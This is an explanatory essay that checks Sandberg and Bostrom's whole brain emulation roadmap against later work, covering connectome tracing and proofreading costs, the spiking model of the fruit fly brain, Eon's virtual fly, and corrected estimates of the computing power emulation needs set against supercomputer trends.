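A complete scan of a brain would be an enormous stack of grey images, with nothing to mark where one cell ends and the next begins. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the steps for turning it into a model. Software lines up the images, removes noise and fills in missing patches. It then traces the cells, finds the synapses, sorts the neurons into types and records which connects to which. The last step is to estimate the numbers a simulation needs, such as the strength of each synapse. The finished model also needs a body and an environment.

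They expected the early steps to need mainly a lot of computing, and considered the last step the hardest and least understood. That still looks right, except that tracing has also needed much human labour.

### Cleaning up the images

Slices of tissue shrink, stretch and skew, so a program has to shift, rotate and warp each image to fit its neighbours. Noise is easier to remove when its cause is known. The team behind Bruce McCormick's optical microscope, for instance, had already learned to remove variations in lighting and the marks of a vibrating knife.

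The tissue lost at the cuts between blocks is a more serious problem. In McCormick's instrument, the damaged layer was up to 5 micrometres wide, about a hundred times the width of the thinnest axons. A wrong match across it would connect an axon to the wrong cells. Sandberg and Bostrom gave this high priority and suggested filling small gaps with the most likely guess and large ones with generic neurons.

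Google now does something similar for small gaps. In International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michal Januszewski of Google Research describes an image-generating AI model that fills in the seams between blocks, so that later software can mostly ignore them. The generated tissue is plausible but may differ from what was there. This should do little harm in a narrow gap, but filling a large gap with generic neurons would leave out whatever that part of the brain had learned.

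### Tracing the cells

In 2008 people still did most tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A fruit fly's brain is about 17.5 million cubic micrometres, so tracing one this way would take roughly 9,000 to 17,500 person-years. Earlier attempts at automation had failed. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the 2026 map of the male fly, was a student at the British laboratory that mapped the worm *C. elegans*. He recalls that the mappers bought a giant computer, took about two years to realise that it was far too weak, and went back to photographic prints and coloured markers.

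Many of the programs that Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed looked for tubes and followed them through the images. These programs handled the spines on dendrites poorly. Programs that learned from real examples seemed more robust, and this approach has since become the dominant one.

Google's version, the flood-filling network, is a neural network trained on tissue that people have already traced. It starts from a point inside a cell and estimates which of the surrounding voxels belong to the same cell. It then moves to the edge of the filled region and repeats this until the region stops growing. Google ran such networks on thousands of its specialised chips to trace the neurons of a fly brain, according to VentureBeat. Other programs first find the boundaries between cells and then join the pieces that seem to belong together.

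All these programs make split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. Even a low error rate does a lot of damage, because one break near the start of an axon can cut off thousands of synapses, and one false merge can give a neuron the connections of another. According to *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025), automated tracing is now exceptionally accurate, but large connectomes still need proofreading to remove both kinds of error.

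### What proofreading costs

Twenty-nine expert proofreaders worked on the male fly's nervous system over three years, a total of about 44 person-years according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. They first reattached cell bodies that the software had separated from their axons, then broke up the major false merges. The work averaged about half an hour for each of the 166,000 neurons. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the first complete map of a female fly's brain took 33 person-years.

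Neither figure is for a perfect map. *Autoproof* (2025) describes checking an entire segmentation as intractable at this scale, so teams follow set procedures until the connectome reaches a chosen level of completeness. A neuroscientist studying the main pathways can tolerate some missing twigs, but it is less clear that an emulation could, since some of what an individual has learned may be in the connections on those twigs.

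The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that the cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, which happens to match the low end of Wellcome's estimate for proofreading a mouse brain. The human brain's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion, though the actual cost would probably be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated.

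PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, is meant to reduce this labour. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues including Kenneth Hayworth, describes a system that traces fragments of neurons, works out the possible ways to join them, and then checks whether each resulting shape is plausible for a whole neuron. The last step uses information that a purely local method lacks. For example, two fragments may appear to fit where they touch, but joining them would produce a neuron with two cell bodies.

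PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors on the axons in one sample of mouse cortex as the best earlier method did. Januszewski and colleagues estimate that this would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster. Asimov Press puts the new rate at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If those are hours of human work, as the comparison suggests, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years. Wellcome had estimated 100,000, about 27 times as many. At the cost per person-year implied by Wellcome's figures, proofreading would cost $260 million to $780 million, similar to or somewhat more than the imaging.

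This is a very large improvement, if it holds for dendrites, other brain regions and other kinds of image. A human brain would still take almost nine million person-years. Further progress may come partly from using proofreaders' existing corrections as training examples. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 expert decisions from fly, zebrafish, mouse and human tissue and trained a single network on them. They still call proofreading the rate-limiting step in mapping brains at the level of synapses.

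Sandberg and Bostrom did not estimate this labour in their chapter on image processing. They thought the computing might be a bottleneck for early emulations, but that faster computers would remove it. Computers got faster, but much of the improvement in image processing came from better neural networks, and people still had to correct the results.

### Can structure reveal function?

Tracing gives the shapes of the cells and the positions of their synapses. A simulation also requires information that electron microscope images don't show directly: whether each synapse excites or inhibits, how strongly it acts, and how each neuron responds to its inputs.

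In 2008, researchers could partly infer a synapse's effect and its transmitter from its appearance. Between 75% and 95% of synapses in the cortex have a thick dark layer on the receiving side, and most of these excite the receiving cell. The others have a thin layer and seem to inhibit it. The packets that hold the transmitter also differ in appearance. Small clear ones mostly contain fast-acting transmitters, while large ones with dark centres contain neuropeptides or substances like dopamine. Sandberg and Bostrom knew of no other visual sign of which transmitter a synapse used.

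A neuron's shape also gives some indication of how it works, but not a reliable one. The five cell types of the cerebellar cortex are easy to tell apart by shape. But some studies of one class of large cell in the cerebral cortex had found a link between shape and firing pattern, and others had not. Neurons with the same shape may also work differently. Biologists had named a little over thirty types of neuron but did not agree on how many exist, and there might be as many as 10,000.

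The strength of a synapse is even harder to infer from images. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor needed to pass on ordinary signals. Stimulation can switch them on, but they look the same under an electron microscope before and after. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a scan might have to detect this receptor separately, perhaps with the fluorescent antibodies used in array tomography.

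Recording from a living neuron doesn't entirely solve the problem of finding its parameters. Researchers who fitted detailed neuron models to recordings found that very different combinations of ion channels could produce the same activity. Any of those combinations would work, but they were isolated from one another, so a model with every value roughly right could still behave wrongly. The activity of certain genes in a neuron does correlate with the strength of its ion channels, however, so a scan that measured gene activity might reveal the neuron's type.

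Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether scans can reveal function and proposed an experiment to test this. Researchers would scan a piece of nervous system whose function they already knew, then try different ways of interpreting the images to see whether any recovered that function. If none did, emulation would need a scanner that combined several methods, or an entirely new kind. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended the retina for early emulation work because it is accessible, well studied and not too complex.

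They were too pessimistic about transmitters. Neural networks can now predict from electron microscope images which of six transmitters a fly's synapse releases. But the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls inferring function directly from structure an unsolved challenge. It adds that recordings of spontaneous activity often don't determine a model's parameters either, so researchers may have to stimulate neurons and measure the effects. This is feasible in a small animal, but nobody can do it for every neuron in a mammal, so emulating a mammal will depend on inference from structure.

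### A fly brain built from its wiring

The closest experiment so far to the one Sandberg and Bostrom proposed used the circuit that makes a fruit fly eat. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a feeding tube. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Biologists already knew the taste neurons at one end of the circuit, MN9 at the other, and several neurons in between, so they could compare a model's predictions with a known answer.

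Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from the map of the female fly's brain. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V₀ its resting value of −52 millivolts. The term g is the total input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value over about T = 20 milliseconds, and g itself fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each receiving neuron by

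(number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts.

By these equations, a spike arriving through about 160 excitatory synapses at once is just enough to make a resting neuron fire.

The plus or minus sign comes from the predicted transmitters. A neuron counts as inhibitory if more than half of its synapses appear to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier research, except the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that a strong sugar signal would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, but it also depends on the wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations.

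They first checked the model against ten types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to feeding. It correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar, and that activating any one of eight would trigger MN9. Experiments had shown that flies need five of the ten to respond normally to sugar, and the model identified three of the five.

The model's predictions about things nobody knew yet are more impressive. Researchers had associated one group of taste neurons with attraction to slightly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues genetically modified flies so that light would activate these neurons, and found that both predictions were correct.

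They also tested the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, although you would expect both to activate it based on the synapse counts alone. This is apparently because the second group also excites neurons that inhibit the cell. Recordings from living flies confirmed the difference.

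The model's failures pointed to features of real neurons that it left out. In real flies, activating a neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits a second neuron that would otherwise hold the response back. In the model, all neurons are silent until stimulated, so Phantom had no activity to inhibit. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. Blocking a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea.

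The model's behavior depended heavily on which synapses were treated as excitatory and which as inhibitory. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and nobody can yet determine its effect at every synapse. When Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

### What the 95% measures

The 95% accuracy that Futurism reported for the 2024 model's predictions of motor behaviour almost certainly comes from a test on real flies. Futurism said the fly was simulated, but the model did not include one. Shiu and colleagues took 106 types of neuron from the brain's main feeding region and activated each type with light in ten living flies to see whether the proboscis lifted. They then activated the same types in the model at 50 spikes a second and checked whether MN9 fired at all.

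| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But the proboscis lifted for only 14 types, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model correctly predicted 10 of the 14, or 71%, with one false alarm. This is a good result for such a simple model, but predicting whether one muscle movement occurs is far from predicting what a fly will do.

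Shiu and colleagues report lower accuracy for the model as a whole. Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding the 106 from this experiment. They also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

The worm signal-propagation atlas of 2023 seems to contradict these results, since simulations from the worm's wiring predicted its neural activity very badly. This is partly because the worm test was harder. It required predicting how strongly thousands of pairs of neurons affect each other, while the fly tests mostly required predicting whether a neuron would respond at all. Shiu and colleagues also chose circuits that run from a known sense to a known movement, and they expect their model to do badly wherever neuropeptides or constant background inhibition are important. Wiring and transmitters together therefore seem to be enough to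 predict roughly which neurons take part in some reflexes, but nobody has shown that they are enough for the rest of a fly's behaviour.

By the roadmap's standards the model falls short even of level 4, because its neurons are all identical and cannot learn.

### Other models of the fly

A similar model of simple spiking neurons reproduces the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. Another group used Shiu and colleagues' model to look for neurons that control walking. They activated the walking neurons together with the sugar neurons, which are known to make a fly stop, and correctly identified cells that regulate its movement.

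Some researchers fill in the missing numbers by training. They fix the wiring and give the network a task that the real circuit performs, such as detecting motion. A learning program then adjusts the unknown strengths until the network does the task well, and the researchers check whether the artificial neurons behave like the real ones. One model of this kind has 734 adjustable values, while the model by Shiu and colleagues has one. The method requires knowing what the circuit is for. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to emulate brains without that knowledge, and for most of a human brain nobody could specify the task.

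Flies may also be an unusually favourable case. Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about AI, points out that flies' wiring is very similar between individuals and largely determines how their circuits work, while learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. A model with fixed, averaged neurons would probably leave out more of how the brain works in a mouse than in a fly.

### The body and its surroundings

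Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between adequate and convincing versions of an emulation's body and environment. An adequate body gives the emulation enough of the right signals to function, while a convincing one feels nearly or wholly like the original. Early emulations would need only an adequate body and environment, and people might need a convincing world mainly for their long-term wellbeing.

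They did not expect the body to be a major bottleneck. By 2008 researchers had simulated the bodies of worms, lampreys and stick insects, along with the hind legs of a cat, and had connected some of them to simulated nerve circuits. One human model had 200 rigid bones and over 300 ways to move, and ran on an ordinary workstation. Realistic soft muscles would take far more computing, on the order of a hundred teraFLOPS for the whole body. (One teraFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations a second.)

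Game engines already offered adequate sight and sound for a virtual environment. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that images indistinguishable from reality would take about 500 to 1,000 teraFLOPS, though an emulation would need full detail only at the centre of its gaze. Simulating sound exactly in a room two metres on each side would take up to 16 teraFLOPS. Touch needs updates about a thousand times a second, and eating would require a detailed model of what is in the mouth. Nobody had worked on smell or taste in virtual reality, mainly for lack of devices to deliver them to people, but an emulation would not need such devices. Small physical errors should not matter much, since people who are not paying attention can miss a 20% change in an object's length.

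The forecast about bodies has held up well for small animals. The Swiss university EPFL has built a detailed virtual fly called NeuroMechFly, now in its second version, which other groups can use. Connecting a brain to such a body is harder, because a map of the brain alone doesn't show which neurons move which muscles, so the modeller has to decide.

### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to emulate mouse and then human brains, released a video of a virtual fly walking, rubbing its front legs together and drinking. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation "that produces multiple behaviors". He said that the company had connected its brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body, so that sensory signals passed through the complete connectome and moved the body. Earlier virtual flies, including one from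 Google DeepMind, had learned to move by trial and error without a connectome. He considered the brain model a copy of a biological brain and thought that emulating a mouse was now only a matter of scale.

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was based on the one published in 2024, whose first author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. The connection between brain and body was new, and Eon had not released the code for it, so outsiders could not tell how much of the movement came from the connectome.

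The map behind the 2024 model covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which carries motor signals to a fly's body. Shiu and colleagues chose to model feeding partly because that circuit lies entirely within the mapped volume. A model of this brain could produce a command to walk, but something else would have to turn the command into coordinated steps of six legs. Eon could test how much the wiring contributes by shuffling the connection strengths, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding. If the simulated fly still walked and groomed convincingly, the body's controller would be producing most of that behavior.

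The new male map removes one of these obstacles because it includes the nerve cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* dates the map's journal publication to 3 September 2026, and within days hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could trace did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one demonstration, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, admitted that it had been trained on a single song and could not play others. Some projects put a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, and that program could do the job almost regardless of the wiring. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies", and he considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem. His article is about the September videos, but his judgement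 is hard to reconcile with Eon's claim to have closed the loop in March.

Eon's fly is not an emulation of a fly's brain by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because it leaves out learning, neuropeptides, hunger and all background activity. It may still be a useful step, since a body allows tests that a brain model alone does not. The claim about mice is much weaker, because nobody has mapped a mouse's brain and the parts missing from the fly model, especially learning, are likely to matter more in a mammal.

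### Why nobody has emulated the worm

The whole-brain model of the fly is now more successful than that of *C. elegans*, even though the fly has more than four hundred times as many neurons and biologists have had the worm's wiring since 1986.

Volunteers started OpenWorm, an open-source project, in 2011 to simulate the worm's cells and body together. It has produced a worm body that moves in simulated fluid, and software for running the nervous system at different levels of detail, but no virtual worm with the full behaviour of a real one. The Decoder contrasts OpenWorm's 302 neurons with Eon's 125,000, which is a little misleading because computing power was never the main difficulty with the worm.

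The difficulty has been measuring the neurons' activity. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that biologists still lacked detailed electrical recordings from the worm's neurons, probably because the cells are so small. Without recordings, a modeller knows which neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, and often not whether they excite or inhibit. The simple spiking neuron model that works tolerably for flies also fits the worm's smoothly varying voltages poorly, and the wiring diagram leaves out the worm's many neuropeptide signals. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that animals with larger neurons, such as snails and fruit flies, might make better subjects, which proved right for flies.

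Newer models of the worm combine wiring with recordings of activity, or put a simulated nervous system in a simulated body. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, such models have reproduced specific behaviours. But a model fitted to one behaviour may fail on another, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a virtual worm is good enough.

Some researchers now propose to measure the worm's nervous system systematically, using light to activate and silence neurons until they know how each one turns its inputs into outputs. That would supply much of what Sandberg and Bostrom called a complete inventory. Using this worm as their example, they defined it as the connections together with the electrical properties of every cell and synapse. Forty years after the wiring diagram, biologists have only the connections.

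## The computing power the roadmap called for

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much memory and processing speed a computer would need to run an emulation at each level of detail. They multiplied the number of items a model has to track by the storage and arithmetic each item needs, then used hardware trends to work out when a machine of that size would become affordable. Their totals assume that the emulation runs in real time, so one second of its life takes one second of computing. The totals leave out the body and its surroundings, which would add comparatively little.

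| Level | Items to track | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory | Speed (FLOPS) | Year for speed, ordinary computers | Year for speed, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10¹³ connections | 50 | 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | 10¹⁵ synapses | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ compartments with 10 variables each | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations | 10⁶ | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
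| 7 | 10¹⁹ protein and chemical concentrations | 10⁷ | 2034 | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 9 | 10²¹ concentrations by location | 10⁹ | 2043 | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The roadmap labels each date as the earliest year $1 million would buy the machine. The two dates for speed come from separate trends, one for ordinary computers and one for supercomputers.

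### Counting the operations

The level 4 figure comes from a short multiplication. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10⁴ synapses each, and the model updates every synapse once a millisecond:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10³ = 10¹⁸ updates a second.

At one operation per update, this is 10¹⁸ FLOPS. The roadmap's table allows ten, which would make the total 10¹⁹. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a factor of ten moves a date by only about five years, so the error matters little. The number of synapses is just as uncertain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, which at ten operations per update gives 10¹⁸ again.

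The assumption that every synapse needs attention every millisecond matters more. Most neurons are silent most of the time, and a program can leave a synapse alone until a spike arrives. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom quote a formula for the cost of simulating one second this way:

cost = c₁ × N/dt + c₂ × F × N × p

Here N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron once takes c₁ operations, and delivering a spike to one synapse takes c₂. With 10¹¹ neurons, time steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and an average of one spike per second and 10⁴ synapses per neuron, there are 10¹⁵ neuron updates and 10¹⁵ spike deliveries per second. If each update or delivery takes ten operations, the total is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, a fiftieth of the figure in the table. Simulating synapses that change between spikes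 would take more operations.

At level 5, the model divides each neuron into about as many compartments as it has synapses, giving 10¹⁵ compartments in all. In each one it solves the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels produce a spike, which takes roughly 1,000 operations per millisecond of activity. The table's figure of 10²² operations a second comes from multiplying 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,000 operations and 10,000 steps a second. But the 1,000 operations already cover a whole millisecond, or ten steps, so the total should be about 10²¹.

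An estimate in the roadmap's appendix A supports the lower figure once a units error is corrected. It assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each and 1,200 operations per compartment, for a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. That total is the number of operations per millisecond, so the figure per second is 1.2 × 10²¹. The same row has a worse misprint in its memory requirement, which it lists as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits although its inputs give about 10¹⁷. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* quotes the misprinted memory figure as the upper end of the roadmap's range.

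Level 6 adds chemistry. The table assumes ten times as many compartments, each with a hundred substances, for a total of 10¹⁸ concentrations. Updating each concentration 10,000 times a second, at 1,000 operations per update, takes 10²⁵ FLOPS. Updating the slower chemical processes less often could reduce this considerably.

The large gap between levels 4 and 5 comes mainly from the number of compartments. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers think two to five compartments per neuron are enough in many situations. With five each, the channel equations for 86 billion neurons would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, less than the roadmap's estimate for level 4. Nobody knows whether so few would preserve what distinguishes one brain from another, and a very detailed model might need hundreds per neuron.

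Simpler equations could also reduce the computing power needed. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich devised a neuron model that takes 13 operations to simulate one millisecond of activity, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. By his own count, his model reproduces 21 features of neural firing, while Hodgkin-Huxley reproduces 19. However, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that his model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per simulated millisecond to produce accurate results.

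### Other estimates of the brain's capacity

Appendix A collects earlier estimates. Some people multiplied neurons by synapses by signals, as Sandberg and Bostrom did. Others estimated the computing power needed to match the retina, whose function is fairly well understood, and scaled up to the whole brain. Ralph Merkle also calculated how many signals the brain's energy supply could support.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
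|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Scaling up the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy used in signalling | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |
| Moravec, 1988 to 1999 | Scaling up the retina | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 1,000 connections per neuron, 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Thagard, 2002 | Individual proteins as computing elements | 10²³ |
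| Tuszynski, 2006 | Microtubules switching every nanosecond | 10²⁸ |

These estimates are all below the roadmap's figure for level 4, except the last two, which depend on unusual views of where the brain does its computing. The others are lower partly because they assume fewer updates per second. The retina estimates also differ in what they measure, because an efficient image-processing program does not have to copy the retinal cells that do the same job.

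Estimates of memory vary even more. Thomas Landauer inferred from psychological experiments that people learn about two bits a second, or 1.5 × 10⁹ bits over a lifetime, which would fit on a compact disc. Another group counted all the possible relations between neurons and arrived at 10⁸⁴³² bits. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this is far more information than any material system can physically hold.

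In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to do the tasks a human brain does, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would suffice, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. One of his methods counts the spikes that reach synapses, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ a second, and allows one to a hundred operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS.

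Carlsmith's central figure is a thousandth of the roadmap's for level 4, but the two are compatible because his is for software that matches a person's abilities, which does not have to work the way the person's brain does. His figure is therefore more useful for forecasting AI than for planning an emulation.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives a newer estimate for emulation itself. It assumes either the simplest spiking neurons or neurons with five compartments, and estimates that each mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS and 15 to 30 kilobytes. A whole mouse brain would need about 10¹⁴ FLOPS and one to two terabytes. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes for a human brain. Both models leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term learning, so the range is best read as a minimum.

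### How the roadmap extrapolated hardware

Appendix B measures each hardware trend by its decade time, the number of years performance takes to improve tenfold. For ordinary computers, Sandberg and Bostrom fitted an exponential curve to inflation-adjusted historical prices and found that the number of instructions per second a dollar could buy had grown tenfold every 5.6 years. Progress was uneven, and fits to separate twenty-year periods gave decade times of roughly 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years. Floating-point arithmetic, which simulations use, had improved somewhat more slowly than instructions overall, so Sandberg and Bostrom used a decade time of 6.4 years for it.

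Supercomputers had improved much faster. In the TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest publicly tested machines, performance had grown tenfold every 3.7 years between 1993 and 2008, probably because builders kept adding processors. The ranking gives no prices, so Sandberg and Bostrom based the cost on one machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which reached 1.026 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS for about $100 million. This gave the formula

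FLOPS per dollar = 10.26 million × 10^((year − 2008)/3.7).

By this formula, $1 million would have bought about 10¹³ FLOPS in 2008 and would buy 10¹⁸ in 2026, but the table lists 2019 for 10¹⁸. All the supercomputer dates in the table fit a budget of about $100 million, the price of Roadrunner, so the "$1 million" heading is too low by a factor of a hundred. For a machine that costs $1 million, each date in the last column should be about seven years later, which puts level 5 in 2041 and level 6 in 2052.

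The later dates also depended on technology that did not exist. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a study that found heat would become the main obstacle within ten to twenty years, when machines reached between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPS. Their figure for level 5 was above that range. They listed possible successors to silicon chips, including optical, superconducting and molecular computers, and argued that computing had already survived several changes of basic technology. None of these successors has yet replaced silicon in supercomputers.

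### The forecast against the record

A machine costing as much as Roadrunner was supposed to reach 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2019. The first publicly ranked machine to reach that speed was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in 2022. By 2026 there were five such machines. The fastest, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, took first place in June, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026). It reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS and draws about 42 megawatts.

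A delay of three years is small for such a forecast, but the machines cost far more than expected. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives about $600 million as a typical price for this class, which includes El Capitan, an American machine that reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2024. At that price, El Capitan provides roughly 2.9 billion FLOPS per dollar. The roadmap's supercomputer formula predicts about 75 times as many FLOPS per dollar for that year.

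| Measure | Decade time assumed in 2008 | Decade time since |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer speed per dollar | 3.7 years | 6 to 7 years |
| Speed of the fastest machine | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| Speed of the 500th machine | 3.9 years | 7.4 years |

The figure in the first row is rough because it rests on one typical price. It is close to the 6.4 years that Sandberg and Bostrom used for ordinary computers, so supercomputer prices closely followed their cautious trend rather than their optimistic one. At El Capitan's prices, $1 million buys about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, which is enough for level 3 but about 1/300 of what level 4 requires.

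The slowdown is clearest in the 500th-ranked machine, which should have passed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS by the end of 2026 on the roadmap's trend. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), a machine needed only 2.857 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS to get onto the November list, and 27 machines on that list were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993.

This is partly because the best chips now go to AI companies, whose computers mostly stay out of the ranking. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that the largest known AI data centres together had the computing power of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. The two biggest sites accounted for 2.1 million of these. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* assumes a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOPS per H100. At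 that rate, the two sites together could reach 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, about twice the corrected requirement for level 5.

AI chips reach that rate with 16-bit numbers rather than the 64-bit numbers used in the supercomputer ranking, but 16 bits may well be enough for simulating neurons. A footnote in the roadmap anticipated something like this, saying that costs might fall by several orders of magnitude if emulation could run on graphics chips, which were then mainly used for computer games.

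Memory prices have lagged much further behind the forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 10,000 terabytes of working memory by 2019, based on a tenfold increase in memory per dollar every 4.8 years. Five years after that date, El Capitan cost hundreds of times as much and had about 5,400 terabytes, though its memory is an especially fast and expensive kind and its price covers much else. LineShine has about 13,000 terabytes of fast and ordinary memory combined, which meets the roadmap's requirement for level 5. ITPro reports that memory is increasingly hard to obtain in 2026 because AI companies are buying so much of it.

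### Brain simulations so far

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom list the two oldest simulations in the table below. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes Compass, IBM's simulator for a brain-inspired chip, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* covers the last two.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
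|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Cortex model, 2006 | 22 million, six compartments each | 11 billion | IBM Blue Gene | 5,942 |
| Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | IBM Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 |

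The Digital Twin Brain runs more slowly when its neurons fire more often. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that each second of brain time takes 65 seconds to compute at seven spikes a second per neuron, and 119 seconds at thirty. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that slow simulations mostly reflected what researchers found convenient, and that even early emulations would probably run close to real time. The human-scale runs in the table are still much slower than real time, even though they use simple neuron models.

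Feng and colleagues described a larger run in September 2026. It simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, each with its own processors and memory. They divided the brain into small blocks and used an MRI scan to set the number of neurons in each. They used a second kind of scan, which tracks water moving along nerve fibres, to set how likely neurons in one block were to connect to those in another. The neurons are of the simplest spiking type and receive random input in place of background activity. The program draws synapse strengths and delays from bell curves, and the strengths never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought biologists did not know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

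None of these models is an emulation in the roadmap's sense, because their wiring doesn't match any real person's. The Digital Twin Brain comes closest to imitating a person. Its makers tuned it to brain scans, and its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched the real ones with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But these signals average over huge numbers of neurons, so many different wirings could produce the same match. The runs do show that computers can simulate this many neurons and synapses.

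Detail adds much more to the computing power a simulation needs than size does. Feng and colleagues mention a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, with nine million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It used 145,728 nodes, about eight times as many as their own run on LineShine, which had about ten thousand times as many neurons. Fugaku's nodes are much less powerful than LineShine's, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

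### Why speed may not be the limit

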